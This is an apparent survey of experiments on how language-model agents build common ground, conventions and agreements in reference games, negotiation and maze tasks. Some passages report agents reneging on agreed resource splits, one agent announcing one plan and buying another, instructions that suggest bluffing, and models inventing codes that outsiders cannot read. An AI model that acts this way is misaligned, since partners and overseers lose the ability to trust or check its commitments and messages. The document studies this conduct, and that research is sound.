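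Pairs of one person and one copy of GPT-5 started at about the same level, 54 per cent, and reached only 70. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep its descriptions very short. Messages in the mixed pairs were then as short as those between people, but the mixed pairs were still much less accurate, so long descriptions alone did not explain the difficulty. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions became both concise and accurate. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar habits of interpretation to build on, which two copies have from the start.

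### The pseudo-pair control

Partners who use the same words may have learned them from each other, or they may both have used them anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities by comparing real pairs with pairs that had never interacted.

Wang and colleagues started from recordings of 42 human pairs playing a game with 20 coloured tangram pieces. One player sees which piece is the target and describes it, and the other guesses. A correct guess earns a point and the players swap roles, while a wrong guess loses two points and the round continues. The researchers adapted the game for 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies, with reasoning set to high. Each piece had a two-letter tag so that the guesser could name its choice, and the session ended if the describing agent revealed the target's tag.

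| | Pairs of GPT-5 copies | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 42 |
| Rounds | 905 | 3,288 |
| Rounds that succeeded | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Words per round | 129 | 21 |
| Turns needed, first 20 rounds | 2.03 | 3.93 |
| Turns needed, whole session | 2.03 | 2.56 |
| Length of descriptions near the end, compared with the start | About 90% | About 30% |

The agents did well from the start but did not improve with experience, and they failed more often in later rounds. People started with more back-and-forth and needed less of it as they went on.

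To build a pseudo-pair, a program takes a round from one pair and looks for a round from another pair with the same target, at nearly the same point in the session. It prefers rounds that also match in number of turns and in outcome. It then compares the words of a speaker from one pair with those of a speaker from the other, as if the two had been partners. Both speakers have described that piece before, but not to each other. We can think of the overlap between real partners as a sum:

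overlap = overlap from the task and training + overlap from shared history.

The members of a pseudo-pair have learned nothing from each other, so subtracting the pseudo-pairs' overlap from the real pairs' overlap gives an estimate of how much overlap comes from partners learning from each other.

Suppose one human pair has come to call a piece "the dinosaur" and another calls it "the teapot". Partners in each pair share a name for the piece, but speakers from different pairs do not. The experiment found a similar pattern. About one turn in five between real human partners contained an expression that both had used, and the odds of this were nearly seven times higher than in pseudo-pairs. In 13 of the 21 human pseudo-pairs, the speakers had no such expression in common.

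For the GPT-5 copies, an average of 97.9 per cent of turns contained a shared expression in real pairs, which had played together for many rounds, and 98.2 per cent in pseudo-pairs, which had never played together. The shared words cannot be a pact, because a pact has to come from the partners' own history. They must come from the training, instructions and pictures that all the copies share.

This suggests that the agents didn't need a pact to succeed, but it doesn't prove that they learned nothing from each other. Their turns were about eight times as long as people's, and two long descriptions of one piece will nearly always have some expression in common. When scores are already 98 per cent, shared history can hardly raise them. A finer measure, the number of distinct expressions shared per round, was about 3.4 for real pairs of agents and 2.2 for pseudo-pairs. Some of that difference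 may be due to the real pairs' longer sessions, which gave each agent more chances to repeat an expression.

Wang and colleagues tested only one model, and all 45 pairs saw pictures from a single human session, though they started at different points in the sequence. Agents played 20 rounds on average because giving away a tag ended the game, whereas people played 78. An agent pair referred to a given piece 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, so it had fewer chances to shorten its description. This can't fully explain the difference between agents and people, because people already used fewer words the second time they referred to a piece.

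The experiment's most important limit as evidence about separately trained agents is that every speaker in the real pairs and the pseudo-pairs was a copy of GPT-5. It shows that one copy can replace another. Models from different developers would probably share less from training, and we don't know whether they would make up for that by learning from each other.

### Measuring how common ground is built

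Models can also score well despite poor understanding. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had copies of three models play three rounds of PhotoBook, a game in which two players each see three photographs and must work out which ones the other player also sees. The maximum score was 18.

| Players | Score | Words per game | Turns per game |
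|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 scored nearly as well as people, but part of its success came from agreeing with its partner rather than working out what the partner could see. Imai and colleagues compared rounds in which both players happened to have the same correct answers, for example "common, different, common", with rounds in which the correct answers differed. When the answers are the same, a player can score well just by copying its partner's guesses. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher, out of 6, in those rounds, while for people the difference was less than 0.1. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses during the conversation, the gap between its scores in the two kinds of rounds shrank to 0.26.

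Imai and colleagues propose four kinds of measure to use beside the score:

- Efficiency is the number of words and turns a pair needs for its score.
- Content alignment is how well a description fits the picture, as judged by a separate program. It did not predict success. People's descriptions fitted the pictures least well by this measure, and people still scored highest.
- Lexical adaptation is how far players go on using words they have already used.
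- Human-likeness is how close the dialogues are overall to those between people.

The word novelty rate measures lexical adaptation. It is the number of words a speaker adds or replaces since the last description of the same picture, divided by the length of that description. Dropped words don't count. If "black dog, red sofa" becomes "dog, sofa", the rate is 0. If it becomes "black dog, leather couch", two of the four words are new and the rate is 0.5, even though the meaning has barely changed. The rate fell over the rounds for all the players, but it fell fastest for people.

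A low rate doesn't establish a pact either, since a model that repeats the same long description every time also scores 0. Researchers therefore have to consider the rate together with description length, and they would still need something like the pseudo-pair control to tell a pact from a habit.

### Training for success and brevity

Models can learn to shorten their descriptions if the training rewards it. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker on simulated games with a listener model, using no human examples of people shortening names. Both were versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. In each game there are four images, and the speaker has to describe each of them five times. A turn works as follows:

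1. The speaker writes four different descriptions of the target, taking the earlier turns into account.
2. The listener guesses an image from each description.
3. A program takes the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It marks this one as better than every longer description and every description that failed.
4. The program picks one of the four descriptions at random, adds it to the history with the listener's guess, and moves on to the next target.

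The researchers then adjust the speaker so that it becomes more likely to write the descriptions marked as better.

Suppose the target shows a man in a blue jacket with a kite. The speaker tries "man in blue jacket flying a kite on the beach", "man in blue jacket with kite", "man in blue jacket" and "man". The first three lead to correct guesses, but the last one fails because another image also shows a man. The program marks "man in blue jacket", the shortest description that worked, as better than the other three. Later in the same game, the listener has already seen that phrase used for that image, so "blue jacket" may be enough. The program never compares a description with earlier ones, and names get shorter during a game because the listener can use what it has already seen to understand shorter ones.

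Vaduguru and colleagues tested the trained speaker with human listeners and new images. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter and its success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, its messages became 29 per cent shorter and its success rose by 27 per cent. By the last repetition, listeners answered faster than they did with speakers that had not learned to shorten their messages.

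Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, were necessary. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages grew 7 per cent longer during the game. In tests with photographs and a model as listener, a speaker trained only for brevity did little better than chance. The human speakers in the study kept changing their wording instead of settling on a name in 9 of 30 games with photographs and 6 of 12 with tangrams.

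These results are more directly relevant to separately trained agents than most. The speaker practised with a closely related model and then had to be understood by people. It also played with GPT-5-mini, a model from another developer, and showed similar trends. Pairs of small networks that train together usually end up with a code that only they can use, but this speaker started from English and mostly just left words out. However, the listener only guessed, so the experiment shows a speaker adapting to the game's history rather than two agents working out a name together.

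Training on human examples can also teach models brevity. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained models that exchange only text this way. The models improved, even on tasks unlike the training data, but still formed short names less readily than people do.

### Naming games in populations

In a larger group, a name can spread until it becomes a convention. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five interactions, and its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a group.

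With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups settled on different letters in different runs, but they settled on some letters far more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no preference.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a game with only two letters, Q and M, played by copies of Llama 3.1. On their first turn, agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. The bias appeared on the third turn, when agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, but agents that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. Overall, 56 per cent of third choices were M, and its lead grew as more agents met M in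 successful interactions.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections. The first is that the simulation makes agents keep the last letter that matched, so their picking it again is trivial. The second is that the models' training data included material about such games. When Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and said the best move after a success is to repeat the same choice. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice.

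In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that, to each model, the game appeared to be against a single partner. If every agent stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. They also showed that enough agents that always play another letter can overturn an established one, which we would not expect if the models were following a memorised script. The share of agents needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

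The reply is convincing on whether the agents respond to one another, but it doesn't settle how much they decide together. When all 26 letters were available, groups always chose A because nearly every agent preferred it from the start. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses a follow-up with much larger simulated groups, whose members chose words with probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. In groups that large, the model's own preferences determine the word, and the interactions only lead the group to it.

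Each of these groups consisted of copies of a single model, and Flint Ashery and colleagues left mixed groups for future work. The preferred letters differed between models, so agents in a mixed group might favor different letters. The game also doesn't involve reference, because agents that all say "M" have coordinated on a label that doesn't refer to anything.

### Codes that outsiders cannot read

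Agents that work on one task for a long time may develop ways of writing that suit the task but are hard for outsiders to understand. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked models to devise compact or deliberately obscure ways of describing pictures. The models could do so, and people or other models who didn't know the code often found the messages hard to interpret.

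When each agent devised its own code, two copies of one model understood each other better than two different models did. Giving the receiver the sender's word list helped the mixed pairs most. This fits the pseudo-pair results, since copies of a model seem to invent similar codes even when they work separately. It also means that a person checking the agents' messages, like a different model, would need the word list.

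### Whether verbosity is a defect

A sender that doesn't know what its partner expects has to say more than a well-informed one, as the theorems on differing priors showed. A long first description is therefore a reasonable way to address a stranger, though several of these papers treat long descriptions as a failing. The games also gave the agents little reason to be brief. In the game Wang and colleagues used, a wrong guess lost two points and extra words lost none. People shortened their descriptions under much the same rules, but speaking takes them effort.

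A long description also works with a new partner. One agent in that experiment described a piece as a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". A newcomer could find the piece from that description, but not from "the batman", one of the names people used. For an agent that deals with hundreds of customers, it may be safer to keep describing things in full than to remember which short name it agreed on with each customer.

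This defence gets weaker as a conversation goes on. Once a partner has found the same basket three times, the sender knows a good deal about what that partner understands and can shorten the description. But GPT-5.2 used as many words in the fourth round as in the first. The extra words take a human reader longer to read, and they may also hurt the agents' performance, since Imai and colleagues suspect that long conversations contributed to the falling scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

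Longer messages did not help the separately trained pairs either. In one of the arrangements of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two agents wrote about 2,700 words in the first round, twice as many as two copies of GPT-5.2, but placed only a third of the baskets correctly. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, pairs of a person and GPT-5 were slightly more accurate when the model was told to be brief.

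Extra words help only if they cover the point on which the partners differ. An order for 500 units can include the item number, the bracket's finish and the delivery address but leave unclear whether a unit is a part or a box. The buyer's agent could reasonably define "unit" for each new supplier until it has received the right number of an item that comes several to a box.

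## Negotiation and joint-task experiments with language models

Both partners in a reference game want the matcher to find the right picture, but a purchasing agent and a sales agent work for different employers, so they may have different interests, and they must also carry out what they agree on. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, by Yiheng Yao, Chelsea Zou and Robert Hawkins, tests language models in a game with both of these features. It also compares pairs of copies of the same model with pairs of models from different developers.

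### A game about sharing resources

Two agents buy from a pool of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each unit of wood costs $1, stone $1.50 and gold $3, and each agent has $18 to spend on at most two of the three resources. Each agent also has three private projects that turn resources into points and can be run more than once. Each agent can send up to five messages, then both submit their purchases without seeing each other's. If they ask for more of any resource in total than the pool holds, they clash and both score zero. A game lasts four rounds, and the pool refills after each round.

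In one scenario, agent A earns 9 points for every 3 stone. Agent B earns 9 points for 3 stone and 1 wood, or 4 points for 2 stone. Both also have a project that uses gold and earns 1 point.

| Purchases | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buys 9 stone, B buys 6 gold | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| A buys 6 stone, B buys 4 stone and 1 wood | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| A buys 5 stone, B buys 5 stone and 1 wood | 9 | 13 | 22 |
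| A buys 10 stone, B buys 4 stone and 1 wood | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joint efficiency is the agents' total points divided by the highest total possible. The 6–4 split of the stone has an efficiency of 27/29, or 93 per cent, and the equal split has an efficiency of 76 per cent. Either agent could earn 27 points if it had the whole pool, so the best joint total is 29/54, or 0.54, of the sum of their separate maximums. Yao and colleagues use this ratio to measure conflict. They built scenarios with ratios of about 0.5 (strong conflict), 0.8 (moderate conflict) and 1.0, where both agents can get their best result at once.

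The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own points, and the best total leaves B with only 2. B has no reason to accept that unless the agents take turns. Over four rounds, taking turns would earn each agent 58 points, compared with 54 if they alternated the larger share of a 6–4 split. Agents rarely took turns. When the projects stayed the same, the higher-scoring agent changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3 per cent of the time. Under strong conflict, missing the best total may therefore reflect the agents' interests more than any misunderstanding.

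### What talking adds

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model played 120 games with a copy of itself and 120 with each of the other two, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds. The researchers kept only scenarios that every model had solved alone on its first attempt when it could see both lists of projects. The models could therefore do the arithmetic, although solving a scenario alone doesn't require reaching agreement with another player.

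Pairs of copies also played some games without exchanging messages. Under strong conflict, talking raised their joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent and reduced clashes from 78.2 to 30.5 per cent of rounds. Even with no conflict, talking raised efficiency from 56.8 to 87.2 per cent, because there can be several good plans and the agents have to choose the same one. Yao and colleagues calculate that this takes at least three messages, in which one agent describes its projects, the other proposes a split, and the first confirms it.

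To find out how much of the remaining loss came from missing information, the researchers ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in which each agent saw both lists of projects.

| | Projects private (%) | Projects shown to both (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| Rounds with a clash | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Rounds with the best possible total | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| Rounds labelled "misaligned mental models" | 37.5 | 1.0 |
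| Rounds labelled "agreement abandonment" | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Improvable rounds that repeated the last allocation | 23.1 | 46.7 |

The information prevented some clashes and nearly all the misunderstandings, but the agents did not reach the best total more often. They also became more likely to settle on a plan early and keep it even when a better one was available.

### One name for two projects

Some of the misunderstandings were failures of shared reference. Both agents have projects named project_a, project_b and project_c, but the projects differ. In one game, an agent said that project_c needed two stone and its partner replied that it needed five gold, and each was right about its own project. In another game, an agent told its partner that the descriptions didn't match its own rule sheet, and asked which rules the partner was using.

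Unlike the agents in the order for 500 units, these agents stated both definitions, but they still argued as if there were only one project_c, even though their instructions included the fact that the other party's projects were different. Stating a definition therefore helps only if the partner considers that the word might have two meanings. Some agents did consider this. In a third game, one agent corrected its partner's mistake about what the first agent's project_b needed, the partner changed the plan, and the pair reached the best total.

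Telling agents to begin each round by describing their projects also helped. In 20 games under strong conflict between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5, this instruction reduced clashes from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent of rounds and raised the share of best totals from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent. Telling the agents to think about their partner's goals had the opposite effect, lowering the share of best totals to 16.3 per cent.

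### Mixed pairs and pairs of copies

Where interests conflicted most, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini did better with each other than either did with its own copy.

| Pair | Efficiency, strong conflict (%) | Efficiency, moderate conflict (%) | Efficiency, no conflict (%) | Clashes, strong conflict (%) | Best totals, strong conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 Mini | 68.2 | 85.6 | 94.0 | 22.7 | 38.4 |
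| Two copies of Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7 | 79.4 | 91.1 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Two copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8 | 61.2 | 76.1 | 38.8 | 32.5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini | 79.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 10.6 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0 | 77.4 | 87.4 | 16.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 74.1 | 85.1 | 29.4 | 21.9 |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together did better than two copies of GPT-5 Mini because they clashed less, not because they found the best total more often. Under strong conflict, efficiency in rounds without clashes was between 88 and 93 per cent for all six pairings, so clashes account for nearly all of the difference between pairings.

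Different training could plausibly help with this. Small networks fail with strangers because partners that invent a code have to make matching choices, but in this game agents that both want the stone have to make different ones. Two copies of a model will clash if each asks for most of the stone and expects the other to give way. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44 per cent of its partners' proposals about what it should take, and GPT-5 Mini 21 per cent, so in a mixed pair one model may tend to propose and the other to agree.

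Two copies of Sonnet 4.5 clashed in 30.0 per cent of rounds, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini in 22.7 per cent. If each model asked for too much at a fixed rate, whoever its partner was, and a clash happened when both did, Sonnet 4.5's rate would be √0.300 = 0.548 and GPT-5 Mini's would be √0.227 = 0.476. The mixed pair would then clash in 0.548 × 0.476, or 26 per cent, of rounds. (The figure is the same if one agent asking for too much is enough to cause a clash.) The mixed pair actually clashed in 10.6 per cent of rounds, so the two models' habits seem to have complemented each other, or the models adjusted to each other.

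Yao and colleagues suggest that diverse behaviour helps, but they did not test this explanation. Giving two copies of the same model different instructions, so that one proposes and the other accepts, would show whether the benefit requires different training. Each figure in the table also comes from only about 40 games.

When there was less conflict, each of the other two mixed pairs scored between the results its two models got when playing with copies of themselves, as we would expect when a weaker model plays with a stronger one. Two models can also clash less without understanding each other better. Under strong conflict, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini clashed less than copies of either model did, but 37.5 per cent of their rounds had the label "misaligned mental models", compared with 21.4 per cent across all 720 games.

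### Forgotten agreements and broken ones

Agents can understand an agreement and still not carry it out. In the scenario with the stone, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed to take 6 stone and leave 4 for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet repeated the quantities, agreed, and bought 4. Qwen then worked out that 10 stone would earn it 27 points and bought all 10, so both scored zero.

Yao and colleagues call this a failure of referential binding, meaning that when the model buys, it doesn't connect "stone" with the quantity it promised. In another game, an agent offered to take 2 stone and 8 wood, and its partner accepted. The agent then recalculated its purchase and bought 10 wood, which would have doubled its points. In its private reasoning, the agent recalled roughly how much stone its partner was taking, but not the 2 wood it had left for the partner.

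The agents might instead have been cheating. Their instructions were to maximise their own reward, and included a sample reply with the private thought "I should bluff." In one game, an agent wrote privately that its partner had lied, then announced one plan and bought according to another, which looks more like retaliation than forgetting.

But cheating is a poor explanation for Qwen's decision to buy all 10 stone. If Sonnet buys 4, Qwen earns 18 points by buying 6 and nothing by buying 10, so a selfish agent that remembered the agreement would have kept it. Threatening to take everything can work if the partner still has time to back down, but Sonnet had already submitted its purchase. Qwen's last message also suggested that Sonnet use "the remaining stone", although Qwen's purchase would leave none.

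Qwen seems to have lost track of its promise rather than of what "stone" refers to, since both agents used the word for the same resource throughout. It failed to keep to common ground because it did not treat that promise as a limit on what it could buy. Showing agents the agreed quantities just before they buy would help distinguish forgetting from cheating, since a reminder should do little to stop an agent that means to cheat. Yao and colleagues leave that distinction to future work.

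The figures for abandoned agreements depend on labels that a language model assigned after reading the transcripts. The label applied to 17.1 per cent of all rounds and 41.7 per cent of rounds with a clash. To check the labels, the researchers compared them with human labels on 40 rounds, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

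People found an abandoned agreement in 8 of the 40 rounds, and the model found one in 9. Two raters labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.2 × 0.225 + 0.8 × 0.775 = 66.5 per cent of rounds. The reported kappa of 0.63 therefore corresponds to agreement on 35 of the 40 rounds, since (0.875 − 0.665)/0.335 = 0.63. The model must have found 6 of the 8 cases that people found, missed the other 2, and found 3 that people did not.

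There were three false alarms in the other 32 rounds, a rate of 9 per cent. If that rate held in the games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, false alarms would account for more than half of the 14.8 per cent of rounds with this label, and a real fall in abandoned agreements would look smaller than it was. Forty rounds are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the small change from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent is weak evidence that the extra information made no difference. For "misaligned mental models", kappa was 0.53, but the fall from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent is too large to be explained by labelling errors of this kind.

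### Repeated rounds and longer conversations

Yao and colleagues write that pairs "consistently fail" to reach the best allocations, which is too strong. Pairs reached the best total in about 52 per cent of all rounds, and 81.7 per cent of games contained at least one such round. Each game gave the agents four chances, so the second figure would have been about 91 per cent if success in one round had no connection with success in the next. Failures were therefore concentrated in certain games, where the pair never found a good plan.

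A shared history could make this worse. In half of the games, one agent's memory was erased after every round, as if a new partner had arrived. After a round that avoided a clash but fell short of the best total, pairs with a continuous history repeated the same allocation 40.7 per cent of the time, compared with 15.9 per cent for pairs with memory resets. But GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, each playing with a copy of itself, reached the best total more often with a continuous history, by 6.3 and 7.7 percentage points respectively. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with memory resets. It usually kept talking until it ran out of messages, while the other two models often bought early.

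*When Plans Collide* divides a joint plan into three stages: learning what the partner needs, committing to a shared plan, and carrying it out. It reports failures at each stage. The stages are a useful way to sort the failures, but the paper appears to use the same game, so it probably does not add independent evidence.

*MT-PingEval* (2026), a benchmark by Eisenstein and colleagues, tests whether language models do better at cooperative games when they can divide a fixed total number of tokens into more turns. Each player has private information. The models generally did not improve with more turns, and often got worse, whereas people might use the extra turns to ask short questions and correct mistakes early. The models used some of their tokens on needless apologies and uncritical agreement. In an image-guessing game, people were more accurate than the models and used far fewer tokens.

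### Two halves of a maze

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) removed the conflict of interest between the agents. Two agents receive text maps of the same 6 × 6 maze, each with about half of the cells hidden, and together the maps show every cell. The agents have up to 50 turns to find a route, and both must agree to every move. They can describe the maze however they like. A third model extracts the route from the transcript, and a program checks it under many possible coordinate systems and keeps the most favourable result. Unusual notation therefore does not hurt their result as long as both agents use it in the same way.

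The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance from the agents' last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the agents stop 2 steps short, they score 6/8 = 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes. Each model worked alone with the full map, then alone with both half-maps, and then with a copy of itself. Half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did clearly worse when they had to combine the halves. Nearly all of them did worse with a copy than alone. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could both solve the mazes alone, but in pairs of copies o3 scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 mini only 0.39.

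Having the same training does not guarantee that two agents will refer to the same things. In one failure, two copies of Grok-3 identified cells by pairs of numbers, but one gave the row first and the other gave the column first, so "(1,2)" referred to different cells. They agreed that the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), but this did not reveal the problem because those pairs are the same in either order. Two copies may be equally likely to use either convention and still choose differently in a particular conversation.

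In mixed pairs, it mattered who spoke first.

| Models | First model with its copy | Second model with its copy | Mixed pair, first model opens | Mixed pair, second model opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok-3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
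| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Most mixed pairs scored between what their two members each scored when paired with a copy of themselves, so the models' abilities probably matter more than whether their training differs. Claude Sonnet 4 is the main exception, since it did better with every other partner in the table than with its own copy. Part of that difference comes from the grading, because two copies of Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore the maze independently, which the instructions arguably allowed but the grading program could not score. At other times, the two copies kept asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on.

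Copies disagreed less than mixed pairs, with 0.60 times the odds of having any disagreement after allowing for model strength and developer. If a mixed pair had a 50 per cent chance of disagreeing, a comparable pair of copies would have a 37.5 per cent chance. When copies did disagree, they were as likely as mixed pairs to disagree about conventions or strategy rather than about what was in a cell.

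### The opening message

The two models that produced the largest difference between copies also opened the conversation differently. In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 set out a coordinate system, described its map and starting position, asked for the missing cells and proposed what to do next. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but proposed no way of naming cells. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style, planned only a move or two ahead and never tried to put the whole map together.

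To measure this over many games, the researchers had language models score the transcripts on whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps, combined them, and did so early. Across 53 pairings, the correlation between this score and success was 0.69. Planning more than three moves ahead didn't help when the agents had done none of this groundwork, and helped more when they had done more of it. Better models are also more likely to do the groundwork. The analysis accounts for model strength, but it can't prove that the groundwork caused the success.

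A second experiment comes closer to testing causation. In relay inference, a strong model takes part in the first few turns and a weaker one then replaces it. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite pairs. The message mainly supplied a way to refer to cells. It could not have contained a complete solution, because o3 had seen only half of the maze. The longer two weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped.

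The instructions may have discouraged such preparation, because they told agents the game was timed and urged them to "hurry up". The models date from 2025, when two copies of GPT-5 already scored 0.99, and their score fell only slightly on mazes of 10 × 10 cells. Stronger models may have closed the gap on this task, though it could reappear on larger tasks.

### Coordinating without discussion

Agents can use an opening message to settle a convention only if they can talk. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models in nine small games designed to isolate particular difficulties. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong, and he can decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove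 a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game, which earns 1 point.

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Alice uses the light, and Bob guesses and reads it her way with probability q, they average

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

This is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. With a stranger who is equally likely to read the light either way, the average is zero. The instructions explained that the partners were separately developed agents and asked for a strategy that would work with them.

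Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless used the light. It wrote in its reasoning that there was no basis for preferring either code, then chose "on" to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described "on" meaning a dog as the natural convention. Gemini used its code consistently, so it succeeded when paired with a copy of itself, but pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 points. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

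The same model did not always treat the same strategy as natural. When GPT-5.2 played Alice without specific information about its partner, it removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When told that Bob was an identical copy, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Wording also affected the choices. Models that wrote a whole strategy as a program often relied on alphabetical order, matching "cat" with "off" or "on" depending on how they ordered the two switch positions. In German, the alphabetical order of the animals is reversed, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

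Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles and include it in every agent's instructions. Their version instructs agents to avoid any convention that they could swap for an equally good one. Models given this text consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game and scored 5. The text reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, it made agents too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played. The approach also requires developers to agree on the text, just as Other-Play requires a shared learning rule.

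Copies of the same model can resolve some conflicts without discussion. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), teams whose agents all ran on the same model had to resolve thousands of conflicts, almost all of them over goals. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed in the first round on more than 90 per cent of these conflicts. But teams using either of the two Llama models finished later on average than agents following a simple rule without a language model.

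Newer models have largely overturned the negative result for strategies written as programs. Hayler and colleagues had models write each program in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues gave newer models up to two hours to test and revise their programs, and asked for strategies that would work with strangers. The models could test a program only with itself or with partners they wrote themselves, and the instructions were worded differently in each run. Programs written by different models still worked well together in Overcooked V2 and Yokai. The best combination was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

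In the same experiments, a written description of a partner's conventions improved scores. The Will-Hanabi bot, a Hanabi program, follows conventions that human players have published. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with this bot when the model had no description of the conventions, and 20.25 when it had one. Two copies of the bot score 21.05 together. The model had never practised with the bot, so the description took the place of joint training.

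### When different training helps

In these experiments, a model's success with its own copy did not reliably predict its success with a different partner. Mixed pairs did better in some experiments and worse in others, and much of that variation comes from the tasks. Differences between the models helped Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini when they had to avoid pursuing the same stone, but hurt Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 when both had to give a light the same meaning. The maze also requires matching conventions, but there the agents could talk, and a clear opening message made up for much of a weak model's difficulty.

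The order for 500 units requires both agents to mean the same thing by "unit", so the fact that mixed pairs did better in the resource game is no reason to expect them to do better here. The relay experiment is more useful because it suggests that a definition helps most in the opening message, before the other agent has begun to answer in its own terms.

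## Experiments on pooling facts that agents hold separately

Agents that mean the same thing by every word can still make a bad decision if they don't share information that only one of them has. The Friday delivery to the Leeds warehouse, for example, will fail if the agent that has information about the closed gates doesn't share it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how groups of people pool such facts, and researchers now run the same experiments with language models.

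### The hidden-profile task

The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the standard test in 1985. Everyone in a group receives some shared facts and at least one fact that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining everything its members know.

Suppose four agents at one firm must choose between suppliers A and B, and every fact counts equally.

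| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| A charges less | A | All four |
| A delivers a day sooner | A | All four |
| A has a simpler ordering system | A | All four |
| B gives a longer guarantee | B | All four |
| B accepts returns | B | Agent 1 only |
| B keeps more stock | B | Agent 2 only |
| B will hold its price for a year | B | Agent 3 only |
| B delivers on Saturdays | B | Agent 4 only |

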